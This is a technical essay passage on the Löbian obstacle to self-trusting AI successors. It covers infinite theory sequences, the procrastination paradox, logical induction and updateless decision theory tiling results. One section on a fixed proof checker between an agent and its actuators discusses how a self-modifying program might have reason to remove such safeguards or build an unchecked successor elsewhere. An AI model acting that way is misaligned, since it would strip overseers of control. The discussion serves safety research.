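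Starting with infinitely many layers does not help. The first agent has to choose a particular system for its successor, and every system below the first infinite level has a finite number of layers. That number may be a billion, but it falls with each later successor. Logicians use ordinals to number the levels beyond the finite ones, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so such a chain runs out wherever it starts.

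Each step down to a weaker system also reduces what the successor can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. A successor restricted to PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights together. PA with uniform reflection can prove it for all heights, because PA proves that every case is provable in PA.

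### A sequence of systems with no end

To let every agent approve a successor, we could try an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each Tₙ is PA plus reflection for Tₙ₊₁. No system in the sequence has an axiom about its own reliability. All of them are inconsistent anyway. Let I be the sentence "every system in the sequence is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
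3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because this follows from reflection for Tₙ₊₁.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.

PA therefore proves that if I is provable in PA, then I is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I, so I is true if PA is sound.

The argument depends on PA's ability to prove line 3 for all n together. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take this ability away by putting a condition on the axioms. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard system of set theory, which is much stronger than PA. Now let Tₙ be PA plus the axioms

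"if ψ(n), then reflection for Tₙ₊₁ holds".

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can verify each case by calculation. Every Tₙ therefore proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁, and an agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that statement is the consistency of ZFC. PA therefore cannot rule out that ψ(n) fails at some enormous n and the trust ends there, so line 3 no longer follows.

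Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these systems are consistent but not sound. They all prove that ZFC is inconsistent. If we add the assumption "ZFC is consistent" to every Tₙ, each enlarged system proves ψ(n) and therefore trusts Tₙ₊₁. If Tₙ₊₁ refuted the assumption, the assumption would be false, so the enlarged system can infer that Tₙ₊₁ does not refute it. Each enlarged system thus proves that the next one is consistent. PA can prove this for all n, so the four-line argument applies again, and all the enlarged systems are inconsistent. Every original Tₙ therefore refutes the assumption.

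An agent that reasons in T₀ can trust its successors, but only by also accepting that set theory contains a contradiction.

### The procrastination paradox

Choosing a different ψ would not make the systems sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. The ordinary numbers are not a model of any of these theories, so each proves something false.

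The paradox that gives the theorem its name shows what the false theorems can look like. Somebody has to press a button, and it does not matter when. A different agent is in charge each day, and the agent on day n reasons in Tₙ. If Tₙ proves that somebody will press the button on a later day, the agent leaves it alone. Otherwise the agent presses it. Now reason in Tₙ on day n:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
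2. If tomorrow's agent leaves it alone, Tₙ₊₁ proves that somebody will press it on a day after tomorrow.
3. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case somebody will.
4. Either way, somebody will press the button after today.

So the agent on day n doesn't press the button. The agents on all the other days reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it, although every agent has a proof that somebody will. In a nonstandard model of Tₙ, somebody does press it, on a day that comes after all the days numbered by ordinary natural numbers.

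One reply is that the agents make an elementary mistake by relying on an endless chain of deferrals. If time ends on day 100, the agent on that day has nobody to defer to and presses the button, so the earlier agents were right to leave it. A payoff that shrinks with each day of delay may also solve the problem, since distant days then hardly count. But these remedies change the goal. People who want a civilisation to survive indefinitely would not consider survival until a fixed date nearly as good.

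### Trusting a successor only about what never happens

Fallenstein's note describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It keeps the endless sequence but asks for less trust. Here Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom

"if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

As before, each Tₙ can verify ψ(n), so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This time the systems are sound, provided that ZFC is consistent. The proof starts inside ZFC:

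1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, and there is a smallest such number n.
2. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false. The extra axiom of Tₙ is then trivial, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Counting back from n, Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ amounts to PA plus the consistency of that system, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
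4. So if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

Now suppose, reasoning outside ZFC, that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can verify this by calculation, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is therefore inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. If a later system Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent as well. By induction, every system in the sequence is consistent, and so every axiom that the construction adds to PA is true.

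As an earlier section explained, consistency gives reflection for sentences of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". "The tank never overflows" has this form if the tank and its surroundings behave like a computer program, because for each time a finite calculation shows whether the tank has overflowed by then. Fallenstein gives the example of the goal "do not destroy the world". An agent with a goal of this kind can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely. "Somebody will press the button" does not have this form, so an agent cannot accept a successor's proof of it without seeing the proof, and the paradox does not arise.

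The systems still become weaker, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. But logicians also measure a system's strength by an ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so by this measure the decline stops after finitely many steps. Fallenstein conjectured that all the systems have the same ordinal as PA.

### Trust for an unknown number of steps

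Another method in the 2013 paper lets all generations use one system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it parametric polymorphism. They add to PA a constant k, which stands for some natural number, and axioms of the form

"if k is greater than 0 and Tₖ proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1)".

Here Tₖ is the system that contains these axioms. It has no information about how large k is. We can show by induction that all its axioms are true for every choice of k:

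- If k is 0, the new axioms are trivially true.
- Suppose the axioms are true when k is n. Then everything that Tₖ proves is true when k is n. So if k is n + 1 and Tₖ proves φ(k), then φ holds for n, which is k − 1, as the new axioms require.

An agent that uses Tₖ performs an act only after proving that the tank will not overflow in the next k steps. Suppose building a successor takes one harmless step. The successor acts only if Tₖ proves that its act is safe for k steps. If k is greater than 0, the agent can conclude that the act is safe for k − 1 steps, and the building step brings the total to k. If k is 0, there are no steps to check. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way.

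From outside, we know that k could be any number, so we can conclude that the chain is safe for as long as we like. The agent cannot conclude this, because it can only prove safety for k steps. It is also unclear what k would stand for in a real agent's beliefs.

*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, accepts that existing solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but calls them "by no means satisfactory". It adds that the solutions' flaws are harder to see because they succeed on the standard examples.

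### Proving that a proof will exist

One can also leave T as it is and change what the agent has to prove, but a careless version of this approach makes every act acceptable. In this version, an act is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The definition refers to itself only inside the provability predicate, so the fixed-point lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. By definition, T proves for every act that if the act is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every act is acceptable, including unsafe ones.

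*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) avoids this outcome in a simple example. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. We want a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a wide range of successors, but never starts a chain of successors in which one refuses the chocolate.

Here, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it by a finite chain in which each program accepts the next. Equivalently, a good program is one that takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The obvious design, called Direct here, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good.

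If T is sound, Direct is good. But T cannot prove this, since it would have to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y. When Y is a program that refuses chocolate, T refutes "Y is good", and the conditional reduces to □⊥ → ⊥, which states that T is consistent. T cannot prove that if it is consistent, so Direct does not accept a copy of itself.

Payor replaces "good" with another property, which we can call "certified". A program X is certified if

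- X takes the chocolate, and
- for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is certified.

Let Certifier be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is certified. Certifier is itself certified, because it takes the chocolate and, by its rule, accepts only programs that T proves are certified. T can immediately prove that Certifier is certified, so Certifier accepts a copy of itself.

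Payor attributes the difference to the length of proofs. Direct looks for one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. Certifier only needs a proof that whenever a new successor appears, there will be a proof that it is certified.

Löb's theorem makes all solutions of the self-referential definition of "certified" equivalent. A commenter had objected that such definitions usually have many solutions, so a program might trust only programs that use the same one, but withdrew the objection because of this result. If T proves that two solutions agree on every program, then the same programs are provably certified in both senses, so by the definition the two solutions agree. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they agree.

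Certifier also accepts Direct and every program that Direct accepts, but it does not accept every program that we would consider safe. For example, it rejects a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is certified. To approve that program, T would need to infer "Y is provably certified" from "it is provable that Y is provably certified", which is another instance of reflection.

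### What Certifier can conclude about safety

T proves that Certifier takes the chocolate and that, for every successor Certifier accepts, there will be a proof that the successor takes the chocolate. But T does not prove that the successor will take it. If it did, T could conclude that no proof certifies a chocolate-refusing program, and hence that T is consistent.

People who accept that T is sound can conclude more. Suppose Certifier accepts Y. Then T proves that Y is certified. Since T is sound, Y is certified, so it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that T proves certified. The same reasoning applies to each program in the chain. As *Working through a small tiling result* acknowledges, inferring "good" from "certified" requires soundness.

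Consistency would not be enough. The consistent system PA⁺ proves that it proves everything, so it proves that every program meets the second condition for certification. If Certifier used PA⁺, it would accept any program that provably takes the chocolate, even one that accepts every successor. The first successor would take the chocolate, but its own successor might refuse it.

On a personal website, Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself. Here, trust means that the agent accepts the copy, though it still cannot prove that what the copy proves is true. Payor calls the method brittle and says that others had proposed the idea at least thirteen years earlier. The method worked because the definition could take an extra box just before another proof search. Payor would prefer a theory in which this adjustment arose naturally and an agent could also trust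 proofs in general.

### Does the obstacle confuse a logic with its interpretation?

Some critics deny that there is an obstacle. They argue that any agent that acts on theorems already relies on the belief that its theorems are true of the world. This belief is about how the formulas are interpreted, so it does not belong among them. It applies equally to any proof in T, whoever found it. An agent can therefore delegate the search for proofs to another machine and rely on the results, much as people rely on logical reasoning without first proving that it is sound.

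It is hard to say how such an agent would differ from the one in the model. If the belief does not affect what the agent infers or does, the agent still cannot prove that building the successor is safe, so its rule forbids building it. If the belief becomes an axiom, the agent is in the same position as the one that used PA*. It can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that shares the new axiom.

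The critics can answer that the successor does not need the belief. It could manipulate formulas without understanding them, as long as it outputs only valid proofs in T. This is a good answer for a subordinate that only has to prove things. But a full successor also has to decide whether to build successors of its own, and for that it needs the same belief as its parent. Leaving the belief out starts a chain in which each successor is weaker than the one before.

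The designers might instead build their own trust in T into the agent's rule. Since they believe T is sound, they would let the agent perform an act if T proves it safe, if T proves that T proves it safe, or if there is a proof of this kind with any number of layers. This rule fails at the same point as the old one. The agent would have to infer from "T proves that a proof with some number of layers exists" that such a proof does exist. T cannot make this inference in general, because the number of layers could be nonstandard.

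### Must an agent prove that every act is safe?

Other critics accept the mathematics but reject the idea of an agent that relies on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that logical certainty is an illusion because an agent cannot prove anything about its surroundings without assuming how likely different surroundings are and how reliable its memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

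This is a strong objection to reading "T proves that b is safe" as a guarantee about a real tank, but the obstacle doesn't depend on that reading. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "according to this model, the probability that b floods the tank is below one in a million". Safe(b) is a mathematical statement, and an agent that acts only on proofs of such statements needs reflection for them before it can approve a successor.

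A commenter on Payor's post suggested that each generation might accept a small risk. If the risk is at most 1 in 2,000 for the first successor and halves with each generation after that, the total risk for the endless chain is at most 1 in 1,000. Payor asked in reply why we would trust the probabilities, and expects that anything achievable with probabilities is also achievable in logic. The suggestion also leaves open how an agent proves the bound for a successor whose own bounds rest on proofs in the same system.

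One reason to insist on proof is that a self-modifying program might make a very large number of changes to itself. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, a billion changes would likely produce about a thousand such mistakes. Some people doubt that any method short of formal proof could give enough confidence in each step.

Demski has moved away from requiring agents to prove that their actions meet some criterion. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the history of the subject as a study of such agents, which ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem. The paper instead studies agents that maximise expected utility, and asks under what conditions they preserve their own properties over time. It credits Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though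 he did not derive a positive result from this. The paper sketches such results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Fixing a trusted outer level

The designers could also put a small, fixed proof checker between the program and the valve motor. The program may rewrite anything except the checker, and the motor moves only after the checker accepts a proof in T that the movement is safe. Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude in advance that every movement will be safe, however the program rewrites itself. Nobody has to prove reflection in T, because the program can change itself without first proving that the change is safe.

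*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a related approach in which the successor may think but not act. The original agent then only has to approve individual judgements as they arrive, rather than affirm in advance that all of them will be correct. For a machine that edits its own source code, this could mean restricting which parts it may rewrite.

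This may be the most attractive option for engineers, since a small checker is much easier to verify than a program that keeps changing. But later versions of the program cannot adopt a better system than T, even if they discover one. The checker also controls only what passes through it, so it does not protect against a successor that the program builds on another machine with its own motor.

Defenders of research on tiling add that fixing an outer level does not explain why a capable program would leave that level in place. If the program cannot justify trusting its own safeguards, it has a potential reason to remove them. Whether it trusts them does not matter if it cannot reach the checker, but once it helps to design the next checker, it has to judge whether a machine that acts on proofs in T will be safe. These defenders see the general problem as finding when one reasoner can justifiably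 trust another, and the answer would also apply to people deciding whether to trust a machine.

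## Reasoners that assign probabilities instead of proving

A reasoner that acts only on theorems cannot prove in general that whatever its own system proves is true, and this causes the Löbian obstacle. The difficulty might come from self-reference itself or from proof being all or nothing. We can separate these possibilities by studying reasoners that describe themselves but assign probabilities to statements.

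### A probability function that describes its own values

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a function P that assigns every sentence a probability from 0 to 1. P must be coherent, meaning that it gives each theorem of T probability 1 and that P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). The language also has a symbol for P, so P also assigns probabilities to sentences about itself, such as "P(φ) is below 0.3".

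A reasoner with these probabilities cannot be certain of every true statement about them. By the fixed-point lemma, there is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "P(G) is below 1/2". Suppose the reasoner knew the value of P(G) exactly:

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 1/2 or more, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of ¬G, so P(G) would be 0.

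Both cases are contradictory, as with the liar paradox. The 2013 reflection principle asks for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The reasoner is certain of every true statement that puts P(φ) strictly between two rational numbers. This still rules out every value of P(G) except 1/2. Every open interval that contains 1/2, such as 0.499 to 0.501, includes numbers on both sides of it, so the reasoner can be certain that P(G) lies in each such interval and still give probability 1/2 to "P(G) is below 1/2".

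No ordinary number is below 1/2 but closer to it than 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Half of the reasoner's probability therefore goes to nonstandard models, in which P(G) is infinitesimally below 1/2. The reasoner can also be certain of something false about itself. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "P(K) is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of K, so P(K) must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that P(K) is below 1, which is false.

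MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *How to express self-referential probability* instead uses an approach based on Kripke's theory of truth. This approach can leave a paradoxical sentence without a definite probability, so we can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down

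We can see what happens to Löb's theorem by reading "provable" as "has a probability above 0.99". The reflection principle then gives a counterpart of D1, because a reasoner that gives φ a probability above 0.99 is certain that it does. But D2 fails, because if φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.992, the probability of ψ may be as low as 0.984, which is below the threshold. If "provable" instead means "has probability 1", ψ is provable whenever φ and φ → ψ are, but K is then a counterexample to D1.

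*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem that would settle sentences like "this sentence is probably true". If a sentence is equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is above 1/2", the reflection principle allows it to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. By contrast, Henkin's sentence, its counterpart for provability, has to be provable.

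### Why the existence proof gives no algorithm

The 2013 paper proves that a suitable P exists whenever T is consistent. The proof assigns to each coherent function Q the set of coherent functions that describe Q's values as the reflection principle requires. A fixed-point theorem from topology shows that some function belongs to its own set, and this function is P. The theorem gives no way to calculate P.

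No other proof could supply an algorithm either. Suppose a program could calculate P to any accuracy. We could then go through all sentences in order and add each one or its negation to T, always choosing one that has a reasonably high probability given the earlier choices. This would produce a consistent system that settles every sentence, with axioms a program could list. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, rules this out.

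### Logical induction

A reasoner that can be run in practice must assign probabilities to sentences it has not yet had time to prove or disprove. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2016, called logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the bettor. That assumption is hard to apply when both could in principle work out the answer but one has done more of the calculation. Logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit.

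The algorithm runs a simulated market. On day n, the price Pₙ(φ) of a share in φ is the reasoner's probability for φ. A share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Each day a separate program adds theorems of T to a list. The traders are programs that quickly calculate how much to buy or sell at any prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded. A profit or loss is possible if it is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The market is a logical inductor if none of these traders exploits it.

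If a simple program can generate an endless series of theorems with very long proofs, and the market keeps pricing them at 0.3, a trader could buy a share in each and gain 0.7 whenever a proof is found. The market's prices for these theorems must therefore move close to 1, often long before T proves them.

Garrabrant's algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because every trader must change its orders gradually as prices change. For example, a trader cannot buy at every price below 1/2 and abruptly switch to selling at 1/2. This condition serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the 2013 principle. For sentences equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2", the price on day n approaches 1/2 as n grows.

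The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but unlike the 2013 function it can be written as a program.

### Trusting one's future probabilities

Let φₙ be a sentence that the reasoner considers on day n, f(n) a later day, and pₙ a probability. The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that

Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ≳ pₙ.

If the reasoner supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above 0.9, it already considers φₙ about 90% likely or more on that supposition. The exact statement avoids the sharp threshold. Let w be a number that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price rises from pₙ to slightly above it. Then

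Eₙ(w · 1(φₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(w),

where Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be smaller, but by an amount that goes to zero as n grows.

The theorem follows from the trading criterion. Suppose the market kept valuing φₙ at only 0.6, conditional on its later price being above 0.9. A trader could buy shares on that condition for 0.6 and later sell them for more than 0.9. Repeating this would bring unlimited profit. A similar argument shows that today's price approaches the price the reasoner expects later.

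For example, an agent has to decide whether to open a valve. Opening it gains 10 if the design is safe and loses 190 if the tank floods, so opening it is worthwhile only if the design is more than 95% likely to be safe. Today the agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to the design being safe. It expects that after another week of calculation this probability will be either 0.99, with an 80% chance, or 0.54, with a 20% chance, which gives a weighted average of 0.90.

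| What the agent does | Expected gain today |
|---|---|
| Opens the valve now | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 190 = −10 |
| Never opens it | 0 |
| Lets its later self decide | 0.80 × (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 190) = 6.4 |

The last calculation uses self-trust, because it treats the design as 99% likely to be safe whenever the agent's later self assigns it a probability of 0.99. If the agent thought its later self would be overconfident, with such designs safe only 90% of the time, waiting would be worse than leaving the valve shut. The agent does not need to know the later calculation or its result in advance. The example fixes a date for the decision because without one the agent might keep waiting, as in the procrastination paradox.

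The theorem describes the long run and does not specify how large n has to be. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor can make finitely many serious mistakes, and can even abandon a belief it held with 100% confidence. The criterion rules out only an endless series of mistakes that a fast program could identify. The theorem also assumes that the same algorithm produces the later prices, so it does not cover a machine that somebody has damaged or reprogrammed in the meantime.

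### Löb's theorem still applies to the underlying system

Logical induction does not change what T proves, so Löb's theorem still applies. If T does not prove p, it does not prove the reflection sentence □p → p. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability assigned to a sentence approaches 1 only if T proves the sentence. The limiting probability of □p → p is therefore below 1 for every p that T does not prove.

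If T is sound, the probability the reasoner assigns to "T is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which depends on how the reasoner is built. The reasoner becomes practically certain that T has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols, even as n grows with time, but it never becomes certain that T has no such proof of any length.

The self-trust theorem relates today's probabilities to later ones and does not give the reasoner reflection for T. An agent can use the theorem only if it acts on probabilities. The agent from the first section opens the valve only after a proof, so it would gain nothing from adding a logical inductor.

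### When an agent has no reason to change itself

An agent might trust its later self's beliefs because it expects to know more by then, and still want to control what that self decides. *Understanding Trust* examines this distinction for agents that maximise expected utility.

In the model, a policy specifies an action for each possible observation. Some actions modify the agent by fixing what it will do after some other observation. For instance, a robot might solder its own circuits to make sure it presses the green button tomorrow. The agent's decision rule tiles if the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one.

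Demski and colleagues study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates actions by the agent's original probabilities. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the counterpart is just as good. But this agent makes only one decision, so the result does not show how it could trust a later decision.

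The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It is told which round it is in, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one. The agent could gain by modifying itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

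The main theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Rewiring itself to press green is worth as much to the agent as pretending to rewire itself and pressing green anyway.
- **Faith in the maximum.** The agent expects that choosing the later action by maximisation will achieve at least the value of the best combination of actions, even though it does not know which action that will be.
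- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the best one in combination with its present action.
- **Knowledge of the rule.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

The proof compares the soldering iron with the best ordinary action:

1. By fairness, forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to and then taking that action anyway.
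2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
3. By faith in the maximum, the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, followed by whatever action the joint maximisation selects.
4. By coordination, the later agent's own maximisation selects the same action.
5. By knowledge of the rule, the later agent will do this in any case, so the agent can simply take the best ordinary action now.

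The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent, and the theorem does not rule out self-modification in that case.

Much of the trust comes from the assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare faith in the maximum to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent does not need to predict its later action, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it could. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which raise the problem that the 2013 reflection principle addresses. Using that framework would make this step rigorous, but no computer could run the resulting agent.

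Logical induction would be a more realistic basis, but it fits updateless agents badly because a logical inductor's earliest prices are almost arbitrary, and an agent that never updates would base all its decisions on them. To plan for its later beliefs, the agent also needs probabilities for sentences that describe complete lists of prices, and these sentences are much longer than any the market currently prices. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution adds rules for the probabilities of such long sentences, so that each day's change in prices can be treated as an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that further conditions of this kind would be enough for a tiling theorem.

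### Relaxing the assumptions

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes his follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the second, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to how a physical machine works, since ordinary accidents can also damage its circuits.

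*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption of faith in the maximum by allowing the agent's expectation to fall short of the best value by at most ε. This error enters at the third step of the proof and does not grow in later steps, so the agent prefers a self-modification to the best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper argues that the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns from repeated decisions.

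One version of this result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. The agent doesn't have to try an irreversible self-modification, because under the fairness assumption it can learn the same thing by pretending to modify itself and then taking the action the modification would have forced. This works only if the fairness assumption holds in the actual world, and damage to the circuits would be an obvious exception. The theorem also doesn't cover a successor with its own separate market of beliefs, and the paper leaves this case open.

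Demski has since turned to a similar question about two reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The problem is to determine when the first should trust the second.

### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement that they cannot prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask whether a program could evaluate such reasons as systematically as a proof checker evaluates proofs. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

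One example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many. The argument can be revised if somebody notices a connection between the two events.

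A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It has a default answer even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The 2022 paper raises the possibility that such an estimator could trust itself where a proof system cannot. To prove reflection for p, T has to rule out every way p could be provable but false. An estimator would only need to expect that its answers are right on average, unless an argument pointed to a particular error.

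In 2024 Christiano, Neyman and three co-authors developed this idea into the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that its answer is 3 too low, it should already have raised the answer by 3. They found it difficult to turn the principle into a requirement that a known estimator could meet.

The self-trust of heuristic estimators remains a proposal. The 2022 paper lists six basic properties that a good estimator should have and reports that no known estimator has all six. One of them is that the estimate for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their estimates. An estimator could also trust itself and be badly wrong. The argument for twin primes works equally well for primes that differ by 1, and gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers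 is even. Christiano and colleagues also expect that even with a good estimator, a valid new argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, so a later version of the estimator that has seen more arguments is not always closer to the truth.

### Small errors over many successors

Approximate trust that is enough for one successor may be too weak for a chain of a thousand, because small losses add up. The total stays bounded if the loss halves with each generation, but losses that shrink to zero more slowly can add up without limit, as they can when the nth step loses up to 0.01/n. The self-trust theorem gives no rate at which its error shrinks, so we can't use it to determine whether the total stays bounded. An average error that tends to zero is an even weaker guarantee. An agent whose average error after a million decisions is 0.001 may have lost 1,000 in total.

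Logical inductors have a good answer to part of this objection, because the self-trust theorem applies to any later day f(n). The reasoner on day 1,000 can compare its probabilities directly with those on day 1,000,000, so errors do not accumulate over the 999,000 days between. With proofs, each agent had to approve the next one in the chain.

This answer works for a single reasoner that keeps running the same algorithm. It does not cover a series of new programs, each with its own probabilities. It also concerns what the reasoner believes about a sentence, so it does not limit the damage that agents in such a series might do. If an agent changes itself permanently, it cannot make up for a weak guarantee by learning from experience. Demski and colleagues observe that such a change affects infinitely many later decisions, and at any time the agent will have seen the results of only finitely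 many.
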